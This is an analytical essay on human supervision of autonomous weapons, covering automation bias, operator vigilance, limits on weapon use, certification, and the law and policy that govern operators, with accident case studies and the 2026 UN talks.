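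In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin measured actual mistakes by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, participants could check the advice against the picture. Using a model, the researchers estimated that cadets had an 8.3% chance of following wrong AI advice, compared with 18.2% for the others.

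This result is more favourable to approval mode, but each group rejected correct advice in about 45% of the trials analysed, much more often than it accepted wrong advice. In an air-defence battery, every such rejection could let a real threat through.

The 8.3% figure may also be too optimistic for weapons, because the cadets gave their own answer before they saw the advice. An operator in approval mode usually sees the computer's label first and has no earlier judgement to defend. Where there is time, asking operators to identify the target before the label appears might therefore reduce automation bias.

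Cadets also changed their answers more often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of the time, compared with 4.6%). Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust, but the experimenters had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so advice from an adviser described as tested was no more likely to be right. An army that tells its crews a weapon is thoroughly tested could produce the same deference in conditions the tests never covered.

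Holding people accountable may reduce errors. In a flight simulation that Cummings describes, participants who had to justify their strategies and results made fewer errors, both when the automation gave wrong advice and when it failed to alert them. She also suggests involving as few people as possible in each decision, since people tend to feel less responsible in a group. Requiring a second signature may therefore not always make approval safer.

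An operator can also approve an attack deliberately and still have misread the data. The Vincennes crew shot down an airliner that they believed was descending towards them. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a case of people wrongly rejecting a computer's output. According to Cummings, though, the display did not show how fast the aircraft's altitude was changing, so the crew had to calculate it by comparing readings during combat. If that was the main cause, the problem was difficulty interpreting the display more than distrust of the computer.

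*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes as a compromise that Congress guarantee a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for time-critical defences. The hypothetical operator from earlier, with a median response time of 8 seconds, would respond within five seconds only about 17% of the time, and one with a median of 4 seconds would still be late one time in three. The exemption would also cover the missile defences where the dilemma is most severe.

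### Limits on what the weapon can do

The ICRC proposes limiting the types of target an autonomous weapon can attack, the area and duration of its use, and the number of strikes, and allowing its use only where there are no civilians. Devitt (2023) notes in *Meaningful Human Command* that the ICRC also wants effective supervision with timely intervention, and a ban on autonomous weapons that attack people. The limits are therefore meant to make the operator's job possible, not to replace the operator.

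Limits on area and time reduce the number of harmless objects that the weapon can mistake for targets. If these objects turn up at a steady rate,

expected wrong matches = rate per square kilometre per hour × area × hours.

Suppose one appears every hour in each 100 square kilometres. A weapon that searches 100 square kilometres for four hours will meet four on average. If it searches 10 square kilometres for 20 minutes, it will meet about 0.03, or 120 times fewer.

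A 20-minute activation also makes close attention feasible. It is shorter than the half-hour that Hawley and colleagues give as the limit of effective visual attention, and the operator starts fresh, knowing the area, the intended target and when the flight will end. The operator would still miss some errors, since Mackworth's participants missed about 16% of signals even in their first half-hour. The operator also needs a working video link and enough time to veto.

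Some weapons already have such tight limits that nobody needs to watch them. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a study for the US Army War College, describes an artillery shell that released two small munitions by parachute. Each scanned a patch of ground about 150 metres across and struck any armoured vehicle it found. The gunners chose the patch of ground, so the munitions could select vehicles only within it. American forces destroyed nearly 50 vehicles with these shells in Iraq in 2003.

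The Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition could search a large area for vehicles by itself, and it passed its tests. According to Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary whom Deveraux quotes, the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders thought the risk that it would attack the wrong targets was too high, especially over larger areas or longer missions.

Restricting a weapon to certain types of target works best when those targets don't resemble anything civilian. The American CAPTOR mine of the Cold War lay on the seabed, listened for submarines and launched a torpedo when it detected one, but did not attack surface ships. On land, an army could restrict a weapon to tracked vehicles and air-defence systems. Deveraux thinks such a restriction would make autonomous weapons much less useful. He would forbid certain uses and let commanders set the remaining limits for each mission.

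One of his examples shows how much then depends on the commander. He imagines loitering munitions over an enemy supply route that may attack any group of three or more vehicles. Three lorries carrying food would match that description, so the profile is safe only if the commander knows that civilians don't use the road. He also suggests that a machine could recognise fighters by their weapons, their uniforms and their presence in enemy-held territory, but Sharkey's goatherd could meet two of those three tests.

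Capping the number of strikes limits the damage even if the operator notices nothing. Scharre warns that a faulty autonomous weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition. If it needed new authorisation after every two strikes, a fault could cause at most two wrong strikes before a person had to decide whether to authorise more.

Limiting how long a weapon stays active helps little when the enemy chooses when to attack. The user of a loitering munition can launch it when the target is likely to be there and watch the whole flight. The crew of a battery that protects a base for a month can't do this, and making them renew its activation every 20 minutes would recreate the long watch. They could wait for a warning before switching to automatic mode, but the Stark's crew had not expected an attack and switched modes too late.

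### Judgement before activation

Deveraux argues that the debate about autonomous weapons dwells too much on the last moments before a strike. In his view people are always in control, because they design the weapon, give it a mission and decide when and where to use it. He wants the Pentagon to spell out what they must do before activation:

- Trained and certified staff plan the mission.
- A commander with explicit authority approves it. For weapons sent deep into enemy territory, this might be a division commander, while a battalion commander could approve less controversial uses.
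- The plan sets flight paths, engagement areas, permitted targets and how long the weapon may operate without human contact.
- The commander answers for the result, and the military investigates any wrong engagement.

Deveraux writes that in missile defence, people have substantial responsibilities before such a system is active and a minimal role afterwards. He cites the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke, who compare the arrangement to a minotaur, with the machine as the head and the person as the body. If he is right, the solution to the vigilance dilemma is to concentrate human effort on the period before the system is active, when people have time to think, rather than expect an operator to intervene at the last second.

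The Tornado accident supports his argument. Several of its causes, such as the overly broad target profile and the missing IFF codes, were in place before the aircraft took off. A careful review before the battery went on duty could have caught them, but an alert operator with a minute to spare could not have corrected them.

Devitt proposes that commanders and experts write an "advance control directive" for a weapon that will operate too fast or too slowly for human attention. It would be similar to an advance care directive, in which patients set out the treatment they want if they become unable to decide. The commanders and experts would rehearse the mission in simulation, slowing down fast engagements and speeding up long quiet periods. An operator at the hypothetical battery described earlier would face a wrong engagement about once in 12 years, but planners using a simulation could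 examine dozens in an afternoon and decide what the weapon should do about each.

The comparison with medicine also reveals a weakness in using directives for weapons. A doctor who reads a patient's directive can notice that the situation isn't the one the patient had in mind, but nobody can make that check for a weapon that has lost contact with its operator. Devitt leaves open whether autonomous weapons can be predictable enough for such a directive to satisfy legal and ethical concerns.

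In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) base their model on the way officers lead people. Under "mission command", a commander states an operation's purpose and the acceptable risk, then trusts subordinates to find the means. Hepworth and colleagues think the more familiar phrase "meaningful human control" assumes simple machines that someone has to micromanage.

Under mission command, armies rely on subordinates whom nobody can watch. This works because a soldier who finds children in the target building understands that the commander would no longer want the attack. But a weapon that follows a target profile will attack if the profile still matches. Hepworth and colleagues themselves judge that several principles of mission command apply to machines only in some contexts.

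The main objection to relying on earlier judgement is that circumstances change after launch. Sharkey therefore requires that an operator be able to notice such changes and quickly suspend the attack. This matters more the longer the weapon is active. If every hour brings a 5% chance of a change that would make the attack wrong, such as a bus breaking down beside the target, the chance that the plan is still sound is 98% after 20 minutes but only 29% after a day.

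Judgement before activation is a good substitute for vigilance on short missions. It works poorly on long ones because someone has to keep checking whether the assumptions behind it still hold. That checking also requires vigilance, although hourly checks may be enough if the relevant conditions change slowly.

### A machine certified to work alone

Mary Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who ran the drone experiments on boredom, calls for "meaningful human certification" instead of control. Her 2019 essay in Technology and Society, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, compares two accidents.

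In 1994, American fighter pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. A controller had given the helicopters permission to enter the area, but the controller talking to the fighters, who was on the same aircraft as the first, didn't know. One investigation counted 130 human errors. In 1999, an American bomb hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. Planners had meant to hit a warehouse about 500 yards away, but they relied on faulty maps and a review that missed the mistake.

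She concludes that people under time pressure are bad at identifying moving targets, and that asking them to do it gives little real control. Even someone paying perfect attention takes about half a second to see a problem and react. She proposes that people certify in advance which targets are legitimate and in what conditions, and that the weapon pass rigorous tests showing that it identifies targets better than people do in similar circumstances. She thinks the military would be obliged to use such a machine if one ever met that standard.

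The embassy bombing shows that both parts of the certification matter. The bomb went where its planners sent it, so a better weapon would still have hit the embassy.

Certification would end the dilemma for the operator, because safety would no longer depend on anyone's alertness. But nobody would catch the machine's remaining errors, so it would have to make fewer of them. In an earlier example, an operator with a 10-second window stopped about 51% of wrong engagements. If 1 selection in 50 is wrong, the machine would have to cut its errors to about 1 in 100 to do as well without that operator. That may be easier than making operators twice as vigilant.

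Proving that the machine has reached the goal is harder. Patriot made about one wrong engagement for every 20,000 coalition flights in 2003. To show with 95% confidence that a new system does better, testers would need about 60,000 friendly flights without a single mistake, since

(1 − 1/20,000)^60,000 ≈ 5%.

Simulation can supply that many flights, but the simulated flights must resemble those of a real war, with broken transponders and aircraft in unexpected places. A fair comparison with people would also require the error rate of real crews, which nobody has published.

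Cummings concedes in Technology and Society that engineers don't know how to test learning systems for unforeseen conditions. She gives the example of software that recognised a school bus in its normal position but misidentified it in unusual ones, which are common on a battlefield. Image recognition has improved a great deal since 2019, but ARI raised the same general objection in 2026. ARI still favours certification before purchase, which would require developers to document their tests, training data, known failures and suitable uses. A commander can learn from this documentation where the weapon hasn't been tested, although it can't prove that the weapon is safe everywhere.

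An adversary makes testing even less informative. Statistical tests treat errors as accidents, but an enemy looks for the conditions that cause an error and recreates them. ARI lists corrupted training data, inputs designed to fool the software, electronic attack and behaviour meant to provoke the wrong response. Scharre adds that weapons of the same type can share a flaw and all fail at once. An enemy who learns how to trigger a fault that appears once in 10,000 tests could then cause it in every weapon of that type. Human crews are less consistent, which is usually a disadvantage, but it means a trick that works on one crew may not work on another.

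For these reasons Scharre would keep a person as a fail-safe wherever possible. Testers can still certify the weapon on the assumption that the operator will never intervene, as long as the army then provides an operator and a stop button anyway. Any wrong engagement the operator stops would add to the safety that the tests established. The danger is that officials will use the operator's presence to excuse a weaker machine, as Hawley suggests happened with Patriot.

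### A mass missile attack and a loitering weapon near civilians

In a mass missile attack, close human control can let missiles through. Hawley holds that even a single ballistic-missile engagement is too complex and quick for a person to take part in directly. In a raid, the operator must also deal with many missiles at once. Suppose that 40 missiles arrive within two minutes and an operator needs 8 seconds to approve each engagement. The operator can approve only 15, so 25 missiles meet no defence. More operators would help, but they would have to divide the targets among themselves under extreme pressure.

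If the battery fires automatically and 1 selection in 50 is wrong, it will make about one wrong engagement against the 40 missiles. That could destroy a friendly aircraft, but 25 unopposed missiles would probably kill many more people. Sharkey makes no exception for missile defence in his guidelines. A commander could approve the defence against a whole raid with one decision, but this would be judgement before activation, because the computer would still choose the individual targets.

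Some limits are useful even here. The battery could fire automatically only at objects that move like ballistic missiles, in airspace that commanders have cleared of friendly aircraft, and only while the raid lasts. A cap on the number of strikes would be dangerous because the enemy could send more missiles than the cap allowed. Certification is also more practical than for ground targets, since few harmless objects move like a ballistic missile. But interference between radars produced the false missile track that led to the loss of the F/A-18, so testers would have to run several batteries together.

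A mass attack justifies leaving automatic fire on for minutes or hours, but not for weeks in a war like the one in 2003, when friendly flights vastly outnumbered incoming missiles.

A loitering weapon near civilians presents the opposite problem. A mistake may kill bystanders, but a delay usually does little harm because the weapon can circle while a person studies the video. Even Sharkey's first level is possible if the video link works, but the enemy may jam it. ARI calls this situation the strongest military case for autonomy, but notes that nobody can then stop a mistake. The weapon could return to base or destroy itself when it loses contact, but the mission would then fail.

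| Approach | Mass missile attack | Loitering weapon near civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for each attack | Too slow, though one decision could cover a whole raid | Practical while the link works |
| Limits on the weapon | Missiles only, in cleared airspace, during the raid | The ICRC would not allow the weapon there |
| Judgement before activation | A commander decides when to allow automatic fire | Reliable only for a short flight |
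| Certification | Feasible if tests include interference and crowded skies | Cummings thought the technology far from ready in 2019 |

Even when a battery's limits are well chosen, someone has to remember to turn automatic fire off when a raid ends and friendly aircraft return. The system could go back to approval mode after ten minutes unless the commander renewed the order. A forgetful commander would then no longer endanger friendly aircraft, but a second wave of missiles might arrive while the battery was waiting for permission to fire. A warning a minute before the change would reduce that risk, and the crew would know exactly when to expect the change, which they can't know about a wrong engagement.

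## What law and policy require of the supervising operator

Deveraux and Devitt would put most of the human effort before activation. The law of war limits how far an army can do this, because part of the duty to protect civilians continues during an attack. That duty is in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

### The duty to stop an attack

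Article 57 requires armed forces to take "constant care" to spare civilians throughout their operations. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military and to choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm. An attack must be cancelled or suspended if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. The protocol counts defensive fire as an attack, so these duties are also relevant to air-defence crews.

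The United States, Israel and Turkey have not joined the protocol. The ICRC holds that customary law, which binds states regardless of which treaties they have signed, imposes much the same duties. In its version, forces must do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend the attack.

This duty applies only when something "becomes apparent", so taken alone it would favour a supervising operator who ignores the display and so notices nothing. The duties to verify targets and take constant care partly offset this. The ICRC adds that those responsible for an attack must keep gathering information up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack.

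Constant care is different from constant attention. An army can take care by clearing the airspace, narrowing a target profile or relieving a tired operator, none of which requires one person to watch a screen for eight hours.

Article 57 protects civilians, so it did not protect the crews of the Tornado and the F/A-18. Preventing fratricide is a matter for each military's own rules and discipline.

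### Why advance instructions are not enough

In its October 2025 position paper, the ICRC concludes that instructions issued before an attack are not a sufficient precaution on their own. It reasons that the duty to cancel or suspend an attack continues while the attack is under way, and that this continuing duty would make little sense if good planning had already met every obligation. On this reading, Devitt's advance control directive could supplement supervision but not replace it where supervision is feasible.

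The duty to cancel an attack can only apply while someone is able to cancel it. Armies may lawfully fire artillery shells, for example, even though a gunner cannot recall one. So the ICRC's argument is stronger against an army that could watch its weapon and chooses not to than against one whose weapon cannot be recalled. But a shell lands within a minute or two, while an autonomous weapon may stay active for weeks, during which a school bus or a convoy of refugees can enter the area.

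The ICRC wants designers to build autonomous weapons so that the user can monitor the circumstances, intervene and switch the weapon off in time. A weapon that doesn't allow this should destroy or neutralise itself, with a backup that deactivates it once it no longer serves its military purpose. The ICRC warns that such features alone do not satisfy the duty to take precautions.

### Whether "feasible" excuses the operator

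Feasible means practically possible given the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. An operator who had ten seconds to react, used them properly and still ran out of time has probably done everything feasible, while an operator who was distracted by a film has a much weaker excuse.

The harder case is an operator whose attention lapsed in the fifth hour of a quiet watch. The operator could have looked at the display at any particular moment, but experiments on vigilance suggest that hardly anyone could have monitored it properly for five hours without a lapse. A lawyer who considers the whole watch, rather than only the ten-second veto window, may therefore find that the necessary attention was not feasible.

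The commander makes choices earlier than the operator and with more time. According to the ICRC, an army can't use an autonomous weapon's speed as an excuse for not taking precautions that another available weapon would have allowed. If a different weapon or method would let a person intervene before the strike and so reduce civilian harm, the law may require the commander to use it. It may also require the commander to choose an autonomous weapon that can be deactivated quickly over one that can't.

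It seems reasonable to extend this argument to the conditions of the watch. Doubling a 10-second veto window can prevent most late responses, as the earlier table of response times shows. If the computer could announce its selections ten seconds earlier without letting any threat through, a commander who left the setting unchanged would have failed to take a feasible precaution, even if the operator on duty did nothing wrong. The commander's duty to choose methods that reduce the risk to civilians is separate from the operator's duty.

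This doesn't make the commander answerable for every lapse. Military considerations count towards what is feasible, and a commander with six trained operators and missiles on the way can't run half-hour watches. A commander facing a ballistic missile may also have no slower weapon to choose. The ICRC's views carry weight with governments and courts but do not bind them, and the ICRC says only that the rules "may" require another weapon.

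### The terms of the Pentagon's directive

American crews also work under the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, DoDD 3000.09, which is meant to prevent attacks on friendly forces as well as on civilians. The 2023 version, which the June 2026 memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update, has these main terms for supervised weapons:

- **Judgement.** The design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".
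- **Intervention.** Operators must be able to intervene and terminate engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", including when the weapon fails.
- **Interface.** The controls must be "readily understandable to trained operators", show the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off.
- **Training.** The services must train operators and commanders to understand what the system's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions.
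- **Limits.** The weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. Otherwise it must stop or obtain further input from the operator.

The interface rule addresses a cause of accidents, since an operator who can see the weapon's mode at a glance is less likely to fire it by mistake. The last rule is also sensible, but it means the operator may have to make a decision just when events have gone beyond the weapon's instructions. An operator who has been idle for hours on a long watch will be poorly prepared to do that.

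"Appropriate" has no fixed meaning in the directive. It can cover a person who approves each attack or a commander who switches on a ship's gun and relies on its settings. This lets one policy apply to very different weapons, but an inspector couldn't use the word to decide whether a twelve-hour shift is too long.

The directive also requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts supervised weapons that target objects such as missiles to defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles from fast or mass attacks. This exemption removes a layer of scrutiny from the weapons whose operators have the least time to intervene, though there is a case for it because militaries have used such weapons for decades and the targets are rarely civilian.

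### The UN text and two more years of talks

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States have discussed one for more than a decade in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. From 2024 to 2026 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) drafted possible elements of an agreement.

Under the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, states should provide understandable interfaces and train personnel in the weapon's capabilities and limits in the expected circumstances. They should also take steps to prevent and reduce automation bias "as much as possible", and ensure that the weapon can be deactivated "in a timely manner" and/or can destroy or neutralise itself.

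Because the draft says "and/or", a weapon that nobody could switch off would comply if it destroyed itself. The draft does not require anyone to supervise the weapon while it is active. It covers automation bias but not the decline in attention during a watch, although either can affect a crew.

The group then revised the text, and the July 2026 version still contained specific measures for human judgement and control. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC urged states to keep the measures detailed. At the group's last session, from 31 August to 4 September, states disagreed about what the measures implied for operators. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, records part of the debate.

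Singapore objected to a proposal that people remain able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Its delegate gave the example of air defence against threats that arrive within seconds, and doubted that a person would have "the cognitive ability or the capacity to intervene meaningfully" in that time. This doubt is the fourth premise of the dilemma. Singapore took it as a reason to loosen the rule, but it could equally be a reason to restrict where such weapons operate.

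Israel wanted to replace "human judgment and control" with "control and human judgment", because the older phrase could suggest ongoing control over the weapon. Its delegate said people might exercise judgment through design, mission planning and activation, without continuous supervision. Canada similarly said that control could be direct or indirect and could come before or during an attack. Bangladesh worried that indirect control would let human involvement become "merely remote or procedural".

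The ICRC's delegate took a middle position, arguing that the law doesn't necessarily demand direct control over the weapon but does require people to control its effects in each attack. The delegate insisted that the proposed measures were all compulsory, but noted that two of them required only that a user be able to do certain things, such as deactivate the weapon.

Human Rights Watch (2026) also wanted the group's text to keep its references to the ability to deactivate the weapon and to assurances that only a person can change its targets and mission. It asked for "human" to apply to both judgement and control. But according to a United Nations transcript from shortly before the group adopted its report, Turkey's delegate referred to "control and human judgment" as the wording throughout the text. Turkey stated for the record that it did not read these words as requiring constant direct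 human control or creating any standard beyond existing law.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), on the European Journal of International Law's blog EJIL: Talk!, examines the definition. It covers a system "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal results and without intervention by a human operator. The group's chair explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. On that reading, Patriot would seem to meet it even in semi-automatic mode, since its crew can switch it to automatic.

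The report went to a conference of the CCW's members in November. *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), by researchers for the German Bundestag, had described a binding agreement as rather unlikely because of American and Russian opposition. The conference ended on 21 November with a promise to develop new rules within two years, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and the agreement leaves open whether the new rules will be binding.

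While negotiations continue under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), operators remain bound by existing law, and any further duty to supervise depends on national policy. The CCW works by consensus, so a state that objects to continuous supervision can keep it out of the eventual text. Reuters reports that some observers and former military officials therefore want states to consider negotiating elsewhere.

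### Who answers for a missed wrong engagement

Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, asks what would have followed if the Tornado had been a civilian aircraft. In such a case, a supervised weapon would select an airliner, the operator would fail to stop it, and everyone on board would die.

An operator who recognises the machine's mistake and deliberately lets the attack go ahead could be guilty of a war crime. Criminal responsibility is much harder to establish for an operator who trusted the machine and never noticed, because war crimes require a guilty state of mind. Coco warns that automation bias or complacency may mean the operator did not have one.

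The mental state required to convict an operator depends on the court. The International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge. Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully", and the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia interpreted that word to include recklessness, the conscious taking of an unjustified risk, but not negligence. An operator who didn't notice their attention drifting would probably not meet either standard.

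Complacency can also be conscious, as Coco notes, and an operator who knowingly stops checking looks more reckless. Even then, the risk may be tiny. At the invented battery, where a wrong engagement occurs once in 1,500 days, the chance of one during an eight-hour shift is about 1 in 4,500, and most wrong engagements would not involve civilians. A prosecutor would struggle to show that relaxing for one shift was reckless. The case would be stronger against an operator who had time to check a selection and chose not to, because 1 selection in 50 is wrong.

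A prosecutor might try to charge the commander instead. But commanders are usually liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, and if the operator lacked a guilty mind, there may have been no crime to prevent. The commander could still be directly responsible for activating a weapon knowing that it would hit civilians, but choosing an exhausting shift pattern falls far short of that. So a predictable failure could kill many people without anyone being guilty of a war crime.

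This gap concerns criminal guilt, and other forms of responsibility still apply. Under Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do and may have to pay compensation for violations. Armed forces can also punish negligence through military discipline. Coco recommends legal, organisational and technical measures against overtrust, which would reduce the number of such cases.

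Discipline, by contrast, can fall too heavily on the operator. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this the "moral crumple zone". In her comparison, a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Her examples include Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the pilots lost control after the autopilot disconnected. The reprimand that the Army's board recommended for the tactical director in the F/A-18 case arguably fits the pattern, because the board held him personally responsible for a failure that a makeshift procedure had helped to cause.

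Elish developed the idea from case histories, which can show that the pattern occurs but not how often. Investigators don't always follow this pattern. In the official inquiries into the Tornado and Gettysburg cases, they looked well beyond the people who fired.

Operators should still answer for some mistakes, since accountability can reduce errors, as it did in the flight simulation that Cummings described. A fair arrangement would hold operators responsible for what they can control, such as checking a selection when there is time, and commanders responsible for the length of the watch and the choice of mode. To apply it, investigators would need a record of how long the operator had been on duty and how much time the weapon had allowed for checking.

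### Whether any of these rules can be measured

Other jobs have numerical limits, such as the 20-minute rule for European airport screeners. The rules for weapon operators are much vaguer.

| Rule or proposal | Time to intervene | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Article 57 | Whatever is feasible | "Constant care" by the armed forces |
| US directive (2023) | Before "unacceptable levels of damage" | No standard |
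| UN draft (December 2025) | "Timely" deactivation, or self-destruction instead | No standard, though it covers training and automation bias |
| Proposal by Americans for Responsible Innovation | At least five seconds, with exemptions | No standard |

The American standard is the most specific rule now in force. When the target is a single aircraft, the first hit does all the damage, so the operator must be able to stop the missile before impact. This requirement sets when the veto window must end, but not how long it must be or what share of operators must be able to use it.

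US military law comes closest to a standard for attention. The Manual for Courts-Martial, the handbook for American military trials, lists staying constantly alert, vigilant and awake among a lookout's duties, and falling asleep on such a post is a crime. A court can establish whether a lookout was asleep, but it would struggle to prove that a lookout who was awake had stopped paying attention to the screen.

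Negotiators have a reason to avoid numerical thresholds. A minimum of 20 seconds for the operator to review a target would rule out a ship's last-ditch defensive gun, yet it might be far too short for a drone over a town. The ICRC's delegate told the UN group that the ICRC's measures "don't prescribe specific thresholds" and would vary in detail from case to case.

A standard could instead depend on how quickly operators can respond. A military might require that no more than 5% of responses come after the veto window has closed. The hypothetical operator with a median response time of 8 seconds would then need a window of about 18 seconds. An operator who had followed the scene and had a median of 4 seconds would need about 9. Patriot's 15 seconds would be enough for the second operator but not the first, so the army would have to keep its crews informed or give them more time.

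Such a rule would take a lot of work to enforce, because testers would have to test many crews without warning during long, quiet watches. States that rely on very fast defences would also resist it, as Singapore resisted a milder proposal. A limit on the length of a watch would be far easier to check, since an inspector could look at the duty roster, but it would conflict with the long duty periods of Patriot crews in war zones.
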